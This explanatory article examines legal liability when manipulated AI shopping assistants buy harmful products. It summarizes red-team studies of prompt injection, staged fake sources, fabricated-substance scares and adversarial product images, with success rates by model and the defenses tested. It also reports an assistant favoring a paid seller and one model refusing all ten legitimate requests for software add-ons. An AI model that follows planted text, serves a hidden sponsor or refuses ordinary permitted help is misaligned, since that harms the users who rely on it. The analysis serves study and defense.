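# Liability When a Manipulated AI Assistant Steers Users to Harmful Purchases

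## Who is involved when an AI assistant picks a bad product?

An AI assistant is a system, built on a language model, that answers a user's requests, recommends products and sometimes buys them. It chooses products by reading web pages, listings and reviews written by other people, some of whom stand to gain from the choice. An outsider can place text or images where an assistant will read them, and design them so that the assistant treats them as instructions. Computer scientists call this prompt injection. If it works, the user may pay for something worthless or dangerous.

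Liability is the legal duty to compensate for a loss. Here it could fall on the seller, whoever planted the manipulative text, a payment firm or the company behind the assistant. If it falls on none of them, the user bears the loss. American law has rules for all these parties, but courts and legislatures wrote most of those rules for purchases in which a person chose the product. In *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, published in The Regulatory Review, law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher argue that advertising statutes, disclosure rules and even trademark law assume that a person deliberates somewhere in the transaction. When an assistant makes the purchase, there may be no such person, or only one who glances at the final price.

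### From request to delivery

The user asks the assistant for a product. The provider offers the assistant to the user, and the developer trained the underlying model. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, while a start-up that builds a shopping tool on another company's model is only a provider. The assistant searches for products, compares them and chooses one from a seller. The seller may use its own website or a marketplace such as Amazon, which displays the listing, hosts customer reviews and ranks the results. A card network, the bank that issued the card and often a processor such as Stripe handle the payment. The seller or the marketplace then ships the goods.

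The manipulator is an outsider who plants content meant to change what the assistant recommends or buys. This is often the seller, who profits from the sale, but it could equally be a marketing firm the seller hired. Marketplaces and providers are both intermediaries, businesses that stand between seller and buyer and carry, rank or act on other people's content.

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in the United States on November 13, 2026, shows how these parties divide the work. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the process. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, total and card, then approves with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. This approval creates a record of what the user allowed the assistant to buy. The card network then issues a token, a substitute for the card with its own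 number, security code and expiry date, so neither the assistant nor the seller has the real card details. The seller still controls price, delivery, returns and customer service. The user keeps the card's existing protections for eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents the check before every purchase as a security feature. The check works well against theft but much less well against a bad choice of product. The user sees the items, the total and the card, but not why the assistant passed over other products. A user who asked for a heater under $60 and sees one for $48 therefore has no reason to refuse.

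One company can hold several of these roles and have the interests that come with each. Amazon runs a marketplace, sells its own goods and provides an assistant, Alexa for Shopping. Meta provides a personal assistant called Muse and plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). OpenAI currently takes no cut of Wallet purchases.

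### What assistants can buy in late 2026

AI shopping assistants developed quickly during 2026. In June, Kahn (2026) reported in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* that Matt Maher, who runs a technology research firm, thought customers could not easily get an assistant to complete a purchase. Meta released Muse on September 8. Six weeks later, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up, shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI opened its personal assistants, called dots, to a cheaper subscription tier at the start of December.

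An assistant can now find a product, fill the cart and pay, though the user often still has to approve the purchase. Wallet requires approval every time, and Fortune (2026) reported that Visa expected most transactions to involve a notification asking the consumer to approve, at least at first. OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, product category or time period. Some companies don't let assistants buy from them. Amazon blocked Muse in September, and United Airlines announced in November that it would stop assistants from booking tickets.

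The sums are small so far. Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026) summarizes a New York Times report that Stripe recorded $20 million in orders by assistants between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Over the same days of 2025, Stripe had processed $40 billion in total payments, so the assistants' share was around one dollar in 2,000. At Muse's average purchase price, $20 million is fewer than 100,000 orders. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that orders by assistants on its network ran at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. Forter sells fraud prevention to merchants and has some interest in the trend, but its figure is compatible with Stripe's because orders can multiply from a very low level and still be few.

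AI shopping advice reaches many more people than automated buying does. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them. Amazon counted more than 400 million customers of Alexa for Shopping over twelve months. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said few customers yet shop much through outside assistants. Jassy has a rival product to promote, but Stripe's numbers support his claim. For most people at present, a manipulated assistant would therefore do harm by giving bad advice.

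### A $48 heater

In a hypothetical case, a user asks an assistant for a room heater under $60. The assistant searches a marketplace and finds several heaters in that price range that have passed safety tests and one that nobody has tested. The seller of the untested heater has posted reviews containing instructions for any AI assistant reading the page to rank this heater first and order it. The assistant buys it for $48, with the user's approval.

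In outcome A, the heater does not work and the user loses $48. In outcome B, it starts a fire that burns the user and causes $30,000 of damage to their home.

Outcome A is a trivial loss for any one buyer. But if the same planted text affects 10,000 buyers, the seller collects $480,000, and no single victim has lost enough for a lawyer to take the case. Outcome B is rare and ruinous. The victim will look for a defendant who can pay, and a seller of untested heaters may well have no money or no known address.

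Three variations change who did what:

- **Recommendation only.** The assistant names the untested heater, and the user goes to the marketplace and buys it in person. The user could have read the reviews and noticed something odd.
- **Paid placement.** Nobody plants any text. The seller pays the provider to favor the heater, and the assistant duly picks it.
- **Plain error.** There is no manipulator and no payment. The assistant misreads a listing, say, and credits the untested heater with another model's safety certificate.

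### Exceeding instructions, being deceived, serving someone else

In nearly all of these versions, the user sees the same $48 heater, which the assistant should never have chosen. Different failures led to that choice, and the law treats them differently.

An assistant may exceed its instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) calls this the errant tool problem, and one of its examples is a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. Under the law, a person acting for someone else has authority to do what they were asked and whatever they reasonably understand the task to require. If a go-between is told to spend at most $100 on a courier and spends $150, they may have to pay the extra $50. Software cannot pay, so when an AI assistant overspends, some person or company has to cover the excess. The heater purchase follows the user's literal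 instructions, since the item is a room heater and costs less than $60. But a lawyer for the user in outcome B would surely argue that a request for a heater carries an unspoken condition that it be safe.

In the main version of the example, the assistant is deceived, a problem that Riedl and Desai's list does not really cover. Their "bad tool" is an assistant in the hands of a malicious user, but here the user is honest and the malicious content comes from a web page. The nearest human case is a personal shopper who believes a forged safety certificate. The forger is plainly at fault, and the shopper is at fault only if the forgery should have been obvious. The comparison is imperfect because no human shopper would mistake a sentence in a customer review for an order from the client. Much of what courts would have to decide about carelessness is whether to judge an assistant by the standard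 of a sensible person or by that of other assistants with the same weakness.

An assistant may also serve someone other than the user. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The assistant finds it at $425 and $450, and picks the more expensive offer because the assistant's company has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, the obligation to act only for the client's benefit. Paid placement falls into the same category. "Steering" covers both this case and deception, because in each somebody pushes the assistant's output toward a goal other than the user's. The user will rarely be able to tell which has happened. The best evidence is likely to be in the provider's contracts with sellers and its records of what the assistant read.

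### What the law can give the victim

Courtney Robinson of the finance platform Akoya told the industry panel in June that liability was "wide open right now and being negotiated company to company," as Kahn reported. That describes the arrangements among businesses, which have no common standard for purchases that a user did not intend. It is less true of the general law, because a court hearing the heater case would have to decide it under existing rules, mainly from contract, consumer protection and tort law.

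The purchase creates a contract, an agreement that courts will enforce, between the user and the seller. In the United States a merchant's sale normally carries an implied promise that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, unless the seller has validly disclaimed it. A seller whose heater does not heat has broken that promise. The user can claim the price back, and in outcome B can often claim for the fire as well, without proving that anyone was careless. But this contract binds only the user and the seller. The user's contract with the provider is the separate terms of service, which the provider's lawyers wrote. Maher expects companies to use such terms to shield themselves from assistants' errors, though he doubts that customers will care. He said that if his assistant bought an unwanted blazer from the Gap, he would still complain to the Gap and expect a refund.

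Consumer protection law works largely through public agencies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The FTC can order a business to stop such practices and can in some cases obtain money for refunds. These remedies suit outcome A, with its thousands of small losses, but do little for the person with the burn. Private individuals cannot sue under Section 5, although state consumer statutes commonly let them sue.

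Tort is the law of civil wrongs, and it applies even between people who never made a contract. A victim can therefore sue a manipulator, a marketplace or a provider, and can recover money for repairs, medical treatment and pain. Deliberate deception is a tort. Where nobody meant any harm, most claims are for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. The victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

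In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand set out a test for reasonable care. A defendant is negligent for leaving out a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm times the size of the loss. Suppose that one heater purchase in 100,000 ends in a $30,000 fire because of planted text. The expected loss is then 30 cents per purchase. If a filter would prevent all of these fires, a provider that leaves it out is negligent by Hand's test if the filter costs 10 cents per purchase, but not if it costs a dollar.

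Strict liability makes a party responsible for harm no matter how much care it took. Under this rule, a provider would owe the $30,000 even if it had installed both filters. In American law, the rule applies mainly to businesses that sell defective products. The burned user would not need to show that the heater's seller was careless, but would still have to prove that the heater was defective and that the defect caused the fire.

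Courts generally will not award damages for pure economic loss, which is financial loss without injury to a person or damage to other property, in negligence or strict product liability claims. They leave it to contract law. The $48 in outcome A is pure economic loss. In outcome B, the rule does not bar claims for the house and the burn, but it does bar a claim for the ruined heater, because the heater is the product itself rather than other property. Courts make exceptions, mainly for fraud and for some careless professional advice.

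Causation has two parts. First, the harm must be a close enough consequence of the defendant's conduct. A careless provider would argue that the manipulator's intervention breaks this link, but courts tend to reject that argument when the intervention is the very thing the defendant should have guarded against. Second, the victim in a civil case must show that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened without that conduct. An assistant may choose differently each time it runs, so one would want to repeat the heater request many times, with and without the planted text. Suppose the assistant picks the untested heater in 70 of 100 runs with the text and 20 of 100 without it. The text then accounts for about 50 of the 70 bad picks, or 71%, which meets the standard. If the figures were 30 and 20, the text would account for only a third, and the user could lose even against a manipulator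 who admitted planting it.

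## How easily can outsiders steer an assistant's choice?

The figures of 70 and 20 bad picks in 100 runs are invented, but researchers have tested real models the same way, running a request with and without manipulative content. Their results are relevant to whether a provider should have foreseen the manipulation and whether reasonable care would have prevented it. The manipulation succeeds anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the planted content.

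Manipulators can steer an assistant in four main ways. They can plant instructions, as the heater's seller did. They can fabricate evidence, such as reviews or claims about a rival product, and let the assistant draw the conclusion. They can write content for AI assistants that a human shopper would ignore but that changes what an assistant searches for or how it weighs products. They can also alter a product photo so that it looks normal to a person but the model identifies it as a different object.

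### Planted instructions

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft. AI assistants acted for fictional customers, and other AI agents acted for fictional restaurants and contractors. Each assistant had to find the business that offered everything its customer wanted at the lowest price. It could search, exchange messages, receive offers and pay. The researchers compared an honest business description with five manipulative ones: fake credentials, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors, a mild prompt injection and an aggressive one. They counted how many of three possible payments went to the manipulating business.

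Claude Sonnet 4.5 was practically immune to all five tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash typically sent the manipulator less than one payment in three, although Gemini averaged 1.6 payments under the aggressive injection in the restaurant market. Injection often diverted every payment by GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. The small models also paid more to businesses with fake credentials or invented popularity. Every model took the first offer it received between 60% and 100% of the time. A seller can exploit that without deception, just by answering quickly, which would be hard to call manipulation.

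Those were 2025 models, and some developers have made a lot of progress since then. Anthropic publishes a system card reporting the safety tests for each of its Claude models. The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 lists resistance to prompt injection among the largest safety gains over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attackers' success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in late 2025, Gray Swan's strongest attacks beat Opus 4.5 in 33.6% of cases within ten attempts and 63% within 100. The two tests may not have been equally hard, but the improvement is probably real.

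A low success rate in one setting doesn't guarantee a low rate in another. VentureBeat reported from Opus 4.6's system card that all 200 attempts to manipulate the model in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical screen, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts would work was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The number of attempts matters for shopping because a seller can try out wordings on a public assistant before posting any reviews.

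Some developers' models are much easier to steer than others. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) planted explicit instructions to promote a product. Recent Claude Opus models followed the instructions in 3% to 4% of the scenarios, while two of xAI's Grok models followed them in 52% and 59%.

### False facts and staged agreement

Training a model to refuse planted instructions may not protect it from false claims about a product, because those claims contain no instruction to refuse. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each model answered every question once with ordinary Google results and six times with planted content replacing either the top result or the top three. Across all six kinds of planted content, the share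 of answers recommending the manipulator's product or service ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

| Planted content | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Average of 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Hidden false claim | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 18.2% | 2.4% |
| False claim in the search summary only | 0% | 0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
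| One page posing as an institution | 0% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 14.2% |
| Three separate pages that agree | 2.3% | 27.3% | 52.3% | 72.7% | 24.8% |
| A fake institution and two pages citing it | 2.3% | 29.5% | 50.0% | 65.9% | 37.2% |

Hidden instructions almost never worked, while staged agreement worked on most models. In a separate test on Gemini 3 Flash, one supporting page produced a recommendation 39% of the time, two produced 55% and three produced 77%. Copies of a single page did not raise the rate. These rates apply only when the manipulator's pages are already at the top of the search results, which is difficult to achieve on the open web. Getting content in front of the assistant is much easier on a marketplace, where fake reviews appear on the listing the assistant is already reading.

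The experiment by Louck and colleagues comes closest to the heater case. The assistant compares two products that both meet the user's request, and the seller has added one false sentence to a listing, typically claiming that the cheaper product is no longer available and that the more expensive one has replaced it. Across 90 scenarios, the false sentence changed the recommendation between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time on 17 Google models, 41.1% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 1.2% of the time on Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 tended to check availability with the seller, suggest a third product or decline to recommend the unfamiliar brand. More capable models were not reliably safer, since the false sentence changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's recommendation 67.1% of the time.

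The researchers also tested Google's consumer assistant, with the safeguards that ordinary users get. The assistant rejected the false sentence in all eight trials when they pasted it into the chat. But when it fetched a web page containing the strongest wordings of the sentence, it recommended the more expensive product in 12 of 12 trials. It never did so in 12 trials with the same page without the sentence. A victim needs this kind of comparison to prove causation, and here the sentence accounts for the whole effect. The premium version followed the sentence in 11 of 13 trials, though in one of the other two it correctly identified the same text as an attack.

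A model's good score on one test is weak evidence that it will do well on another. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended none of the planted products, but it accepted a false premise in 9 of 32 scenarios that Louck and colleagues wrote.

### Content written for AI readers

Manipulators can also exploit an assistant's caution. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota and colleagues, 2026) describes a listing that advertises a product as free of a certain substance. The claim is true because the substance doesn't exist, but an assistant that looks up the substance finds planted web pages linking it to a serious disease. The assistant then marks down every competing product that lacks the assurance.

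The researchers tested eight commercial models on beauty products, supplements, job postings and rental listings, with seven options per list and 250 trials per condition. They supplied the search result themselves instead of publishing false pages. Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro were vulnerable in most categories, while GPT-5.4 and the Grok models mostly were not, roughly the reverse of the results for planted instructions. Claude models also searched for unfamiliar terms more readily than most, so they were more likely to find the false warning.

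When the researchers asked directly whether the substance was real, most models recognized with almost perfect accuracy that it was invented, but they almost never called it manipulation while ranking products. Training them to distrust every unfamiliar term may be hard, because they were poor at telling invented terms from real ones that had appeared since February 2026. Davidson and colleagues surveyed 15 marketplace platforms. All of them require sellers to describe their own products truthfully, which this listing does, but none has a rule that protects an AI agent reading on a user's behalf.

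### Altered product images

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) made small changes to the pixels of product photos. They altered a photo of a $50 watch until publicly available image models represented it much like a Rolex. The effect carried over to commercial models whose internals they could not see. With the original photos, Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen 3.6 Plus, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all preferred a $440 Casio. With the altered photo, all six recommended the $50 watch.

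The team also gave ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser assistant, a screenshot of Amazon search results that included an altered photo of a candy watch. Atlas recommended the candy as "more premium" than the real watches. These are single demonstrations, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. Prominent text in a picture makes the attack harder because models read text well. A long answer may also expose the trick by naming a brand the user can't see.

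### What defenses achieve and what they cost

The most effective defense in these experiments is the choice of model, but a provider can add others.

**Filters and warnings.** Anthropic tested its Chrome browser extension against an automated attacker that tried and combined many known techniques. The attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% of the time with the improved safeguards. Written warnings were less effective. Chen and colleagues told three models to examine sources, cross-check claims and look for injected text, and the rate of manipulated recommendations fell from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% on DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax M2.7.

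An assistant can also be too cautious to be useful. The same researchers asked models for add-ons to OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI assistants. Without any attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer to any of ten requests, and in eight it said that OpenClaw or a way to install its add-ons wasn't genuine. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten properly. But under attack, GPT-5.4-mini recommended a fabricated add-on every time, and Claude never did.

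**Consolidating reviews.** *ANTIDOTE* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that changes what the assistant reads. A language model extracts each concrete claim from the reviews, such as one about battery life, and discards general praise. It then merges claims that mean the same thing, so a claim counts once whether one reviewer makes it or 50 do.

The researchers took the product that GPT-5.5 ranked last in each category and inserted fabricated claims into its reviews. When every review contained such claims, the product rose 40 places without the defense and 14 with it. When only a fifth did, it rose 13 places without the defense and 10 with it, so the defense does little against a modest campaign. The defense limits repetition but does not check whether claims are true.

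With consolidation, the share of suitable products in the top ten rose slightly, from 56.0% to 57.1%, as judged by another AI model. The wait grew from 20 to 23 seconds, and the amount of text processed grew from about 87,000 to 150,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, the extra text costs about 13 cents. Suppose planted text causes an expected loss of 30 cents per purchase, as in the earlier fire example. Hand's test would then require consolidation if it prevented a little over 40% of that loss. Reusing the consolidated reviews for many customers would lower the cost.

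Louck and colleagues added automatic checks to the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's set of rules for purchases by AI agents. At payment, the checks compare the cart with the listing. They catch a changed price or an extra item, and they did not block any legitimate purchase. But they accepted all 68 carts in which a false sentence had changed the choice of product, because the user was buying a listed product at its listed price.

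For those cases, the researchers proposed asking the user to confirm whenever the chosen product costs more than the cheapest one that meets the request. This rule flagged all 68 carts. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a premium product with no stated budget, but none of the eight with one, because a stated budget counts as permission to spend. The rule would therefore miss the $48 heater, since the user had allowed up to $60. A dishonest seller can also avoid the check by making the untested heater the cheapest one on the page.

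No comparable defense exists for altered images. Zhang and colleagues expect models to remain vulnerable in the near future because researchers have quickly broken most proposed defenses.

### Laboratory results and real losses

All of these success rates come from experiments, most of them with fictional sellers, simulated purchases or local copies of web pages. There is some evidence of manipulation outside the laboratory. Louck and colleagues cite industry and academic reports of prompt injection against assistants in commercial use, and Davidson and colleagues call advertising directed at AI agents "already a live commercial practice." But none of this research documents a consumer who lost money on a bad product because someone manipulated an assistant. Zhang and colleagues discuss attacks with altered photos as a future possibility.

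That absence is weak evidence of safety. Someone with a broken $48 heater will probably blame the seller and has no reason to suspect the reviews that the assistant read. Nobody will search the provider's records over such a small loss. Assistants have also completed few purchases so far, so there are fewer cases to find.

The gap matters for Hand's test, which uses the probability of harm. That probability depends on how often assistants encounter manipulative content, how often it changes their choice, and how often the chosen product causes damage. The experiments measure only the second of these. A provider could fairly argue that a 73% success rate in a laboratory is compatible with a very small risk per purchase.

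### Could the provider have prevented the heater purchase?

A provider would struggle to argue that the manipulation was unforeseeable. The security document for Google's payment protocol states that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and tells developers to treat every AI agent as a potential attacker. Anthropic has called prompt injection "far from a solved problem," and OpenAI has admitted that it may never be fully solved, as The Decoder reported. Researchers have also warned at least one company directly. Zhang and colleagues reported their image attacks to xAI in February 2026 and received no reply. However, a defendant could use the same public statements to argue that no amount of care would have prevented the manipulation.

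That defense is weak in the main version of the heater case, in which the seller planted an instruction, because the best models now resist this attack most reliably. Hidden instructions worked in 0.3% of the trials by Chen and colleagues, and no injection succeeded in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios for Opus 5. By late 2026, a provider could very probably have prevented this purchase by using a resistant model. A provider whose model followed half of all planted instructions could not plausibly say that nothing better was available. Whether the law required a better model depends on the tests for defects and carelessness.

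If the seller had instead filled the reviews with false reports that the heater had passed a safety test, the outcome would be much harder to predict. In Bansal and colleagues' simulated market, the strongest models largely ignored fake credentials, but the false sentence about availability still worked on GPT-5.5 in 41% of scenarios. Review consolidation would reduce 50 false reports about the test to one, but the assistant might still believe it.

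A more direct precaution, which none of these experiments tried, would be for the model to look up the certificate in the testing organization's own records before recommending a heater. The seller doesn't control those records, so the model could check the certificate without having to recognize a lie.

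## Must the user pay for the purchase?

The seller now has the user's $48, and American law will almost certainly treat the order as the user's own. If the heater doesn't work, the user can usually still get the money back because the product is defective. Showing that someone fooled the assistant helps the user much less, unless the seller did it.

### Contracts made by software

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, wrote the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA) in 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without review by a person. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing. In the drafters' example, a carmaker's computer orders parts when the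 data it receives falls within preset limits, and the supplier's computer confirms the order and ships the parts. According to the official comments, the intention a contract requires comes from the programming and use of the machine.

The heater's buyer approved the order rather than just switching on a machine. Clicking "I agree" at the end of an online order counts as a signature under UETA if the person means it as one. Scanning one's face to approve a list of items and a total would surely count too.

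The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also applies in New York. It forbids courts to reject a contract merely because an electronic agent helped make it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound. Section 9 of UETA attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. Under the comments, this includes anything done by the person's electronic agent, which they call a tool. The drafters wanted orders to be attributed to "the person operating or programing the machine" rather than to the machine.

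In 1999 the person who used a program had usually also set it up, as when a carmaker set its own limits for ordering parts. With an AI assistant, the user operates the program but the developer trained it. A court would still very probably hold the user responsible for the purchase, because the user asked for the heater, receives it and owns the card. The comments leave some room for argument, because the drafters foresaw programs that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically," and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

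### Undoing a mistaken order

Section 10(2) of UETA also lets an individual cancel an order that resulted from their own error in dealing with another party's electronic agent, if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. The obvious case is a shopper who types 100 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page.

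In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood apply this rule to an AI assistant's own errors, such as buying 100 self-heating mugs instead of one, and note that no contract can remove the right. Their reading would give users a lot of protection. According to the official comment, however, section 10(2) covers only errors that individuals make, and the general law of mistake usually governs errors by an electronic agent. Even on Stern and Greenwood's reading, the heater's buyer would lose because the approval screen gave them a chance to stop the order.

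The remaining option is the law of mistake. When only one side was mistaken, that side can cancel the contract if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, made the deal materially worse for them and was not a risk they had taken on. The other side must also have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcement must be unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. The user in the heater case assumed that the assistant had compared the products on their merits. The seller planted text to prevent that, so the user has a strong argument for canceling.

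The argument largely fails if the seller is honest. Suppose the manufacturer planted the reviews and an unsuspecting retailer shipped the heater. The retailer neither caused the mistake nor had reason to know of it, so the user would have to show that enforcing a $48 sale is unconscionable, which is nearly impossible.

When software acts for a party, a court also has to decide whose knowledge counts. Singapore's highest court faced this question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, and upheld the trades because he had not known then that anyone would trade with it by mistake. American courts need not follow this decision, but its reasoning would favor the heater's buyer, because the seller wrote the planted text to make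 assistants choose wrongly.

A retailer might try to defeat the argument by stating in its terms that customers bear the risk of their assistants' errors. UETA bars the parties from contracting out of the law of mistake. But that law lets them agree on who bears a risk, so a carefully worded clause may get the retailer most of the same result.

### A tool is not an agent

In law an agent has to be a person, so the AI systems that companies call agents do not qualify. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law that American courts often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Software cannot owe duties or be sued.

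This can leave the user worse off than if they had sent a human. Suppose the user tells a personal shopper to buy only safety-tested heaters, and the shopper buys an untested one. The shopper had no actual authority to buy it, but the purchase may still bind the user through apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when something the user did, such as introducing the shopper as their buyer, leads the seller to reasonably believe that the shopper may make the purchase. The user would then have to pay the seller but could recover the loss from the shopper. A seller who had tricked the shopper could not claim to have reasonably believed this.

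If the assistant is only a tool, a court may never reach these questions, because the order is the user's own act. The user's unstated wishes are then irrelevant, and there is no shopper to sue.

Stern and Greenwood suggest that agency law could still apply, because the provider is a legal person. If the provider operates the assistant on the user's behalf, a court might find that the provider is the user's agent, based on factors such as how the user set up the assistant and the terms they accepted. If the court did, the rules on authority would apply, and the provider would owe the user an agent's duties, including loyalty. Some providers' terms already describe such a relationship, while other providers may prefer to call themselves independent contractors. The user could also lose the right to object by ratifying the purchase, for instance by keeping the heater after learning how the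 assistant chose it.

### When a payment counts as unauthorized

A user who is bound by the contract may still hope to reverse the payment. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card to $50. Under Regulation Z, which implements the limit, use is unauthorized if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. The user who bought the heater approved the charge, so it was authorized.

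The case is harder when an assistant spends within a budget without asking each time. The closest precedents involve people. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company let the chief pilot of its leased jet use a fuel card, but only for certain flights. He charged about $89,000 for other flights. A federal appeals court held the company liable because letting him have the card gave him apparent authority to buy fuel from sellers who didn't know about the restriction. A user who stores a card with an assistant and sets private limits is in much the same position as the company.

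Regulation E, which covers debit cards and direct payments from bank accounts, is harsher on the consumer. If a consumer gives someone a card or access code and that person exceeds the consumer's instructions, the official commentary makes the consumer fully liable until the consumer tells the bank to stop honoring that person's transfers. The commentary's examples of such a person are relatives and co-workers. Adam Maarec and Meegan Brooks, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, write in Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* that Regulation E offers no clear framework for an AI agent that exceeds or misreads its instructions.

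The user seems likely to have to pay whether or not the assistant is treated as a tool. If it is a tool, the user made the payment. If the provider instead counts as the person who received the card details, the user furnished them voluntarily. Mastercard gives the example of an assistant that takes "pants" in the British sense and orders underwear. The purchase was probably authorized even though it was not what the user wanted.

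A user has a better claim when an attacker takes the money outright. Total Retail describes prompt injections that direct an assistant to send the attacker a gift card. The user gets nothing in return, which meets one requirement of each federal test. The bank could still argue that the user authorized the assistant to pay.

Card networks have added tools for these purchases, including Visa's Trusted Agent Framework and Mastercard's Agent Pay, which verify that an agent is acting for a real consumer. These tools, together with an approval record like the one ChatGPT Wallet creates, help a merchant prove that the customer authorized a payment.

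### Chargebacks for a product that does not work

A chargeback is a forced refund through the card system. The cardholder complains to the bank that issued the card. If the complaint fits one of the card network's categories, the bank takes the money back from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant. The merchant can contest this with evidence, and the network can decide the dispute if the banks do not settle it. One category is fraud, and another covers goods that are defective or not as described, whether the user or the assistant chose them.

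Visa's rules have generally allowed 120 days from delivery to dispute the charge for a defective product. The cardholder must first try to resolve the problem with the merchant and must return the goods or offer to. This process is equally available for credit and debit cards. Direct bank payments have no comparable procedure for defective goods, so a user who pays that way depends on the seller.

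Credit card users also have a right under Regulation Z that does not depend on network rules. If a merchant will not resolve a complaint, the cardholder can raise it against the card issuer and withhold the unpaid amount. In most cases the charge must exceed $50, and the sale must have taken place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of their address. The $48 heater falls below the threshold unless tax or shipping brings the charge above $50. The distance rule is hard to apply to online sales because the parties can dispute where the sale took place.

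### What the big retailers' terms add

Since March, Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026) have allowed customers to let a Target-approved AI agent sign in, place orders and start returns. Target treats whatever the agent does within the customer's permissions as authorized by the customer, who must review the account and promptly report any activity outside those permissions. Target does not promise that an agent "will act exactly as you intend in all circumstances."

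TechSpot took this to mean that customers must pay even if the bot orders the wrong items. The terms are a little less severe, because in a dispute Target considers the permissions in force at the time, account protections, evidence of authorization and the applicable law. One sentence in the terms also limits the customer's responsibility to actions within the approved permissions, but another covers purchases by an authorized agent without repeating that limit. Courts usually interpret such ambiguities against the company that wrote them. None of this would help the heater's buyer, who permitted the assistant to buy a heater for less than $60.

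Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) reach a similar result through an older clause, in which customers accept responsibility for all activity under their account or password. The section on AI agents requires them to identify themselves and to stay out if Amazon asks, but it does not allocate the cost of a bad purchase. Amazon also disclaims responsibility for products that other businesses sell on its site.

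Under the May 2026 version of Walmart's *Terms of Use* (2026), which Walmart has since revised, a customer who confirms an order at checkout agrees to accept and pay for the products. Walmart also told customers to verify the output of its own AI features before buying anything. *User Must Verify AI Output Before Acting* counted clauses of this type on 211 of the 343 platforms that ConductAtlas tracks. A customer who followed such a clause literally would have to redo the comparison that the assistant was supposed to do for them.

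Amazon and Target also disclaim the implied promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. Such disclaimers are often enforceable, but several states, including Massachusetts, bar merchants from using them in ordinary consumer sales.

### What providers disclaim, and what courts enforce

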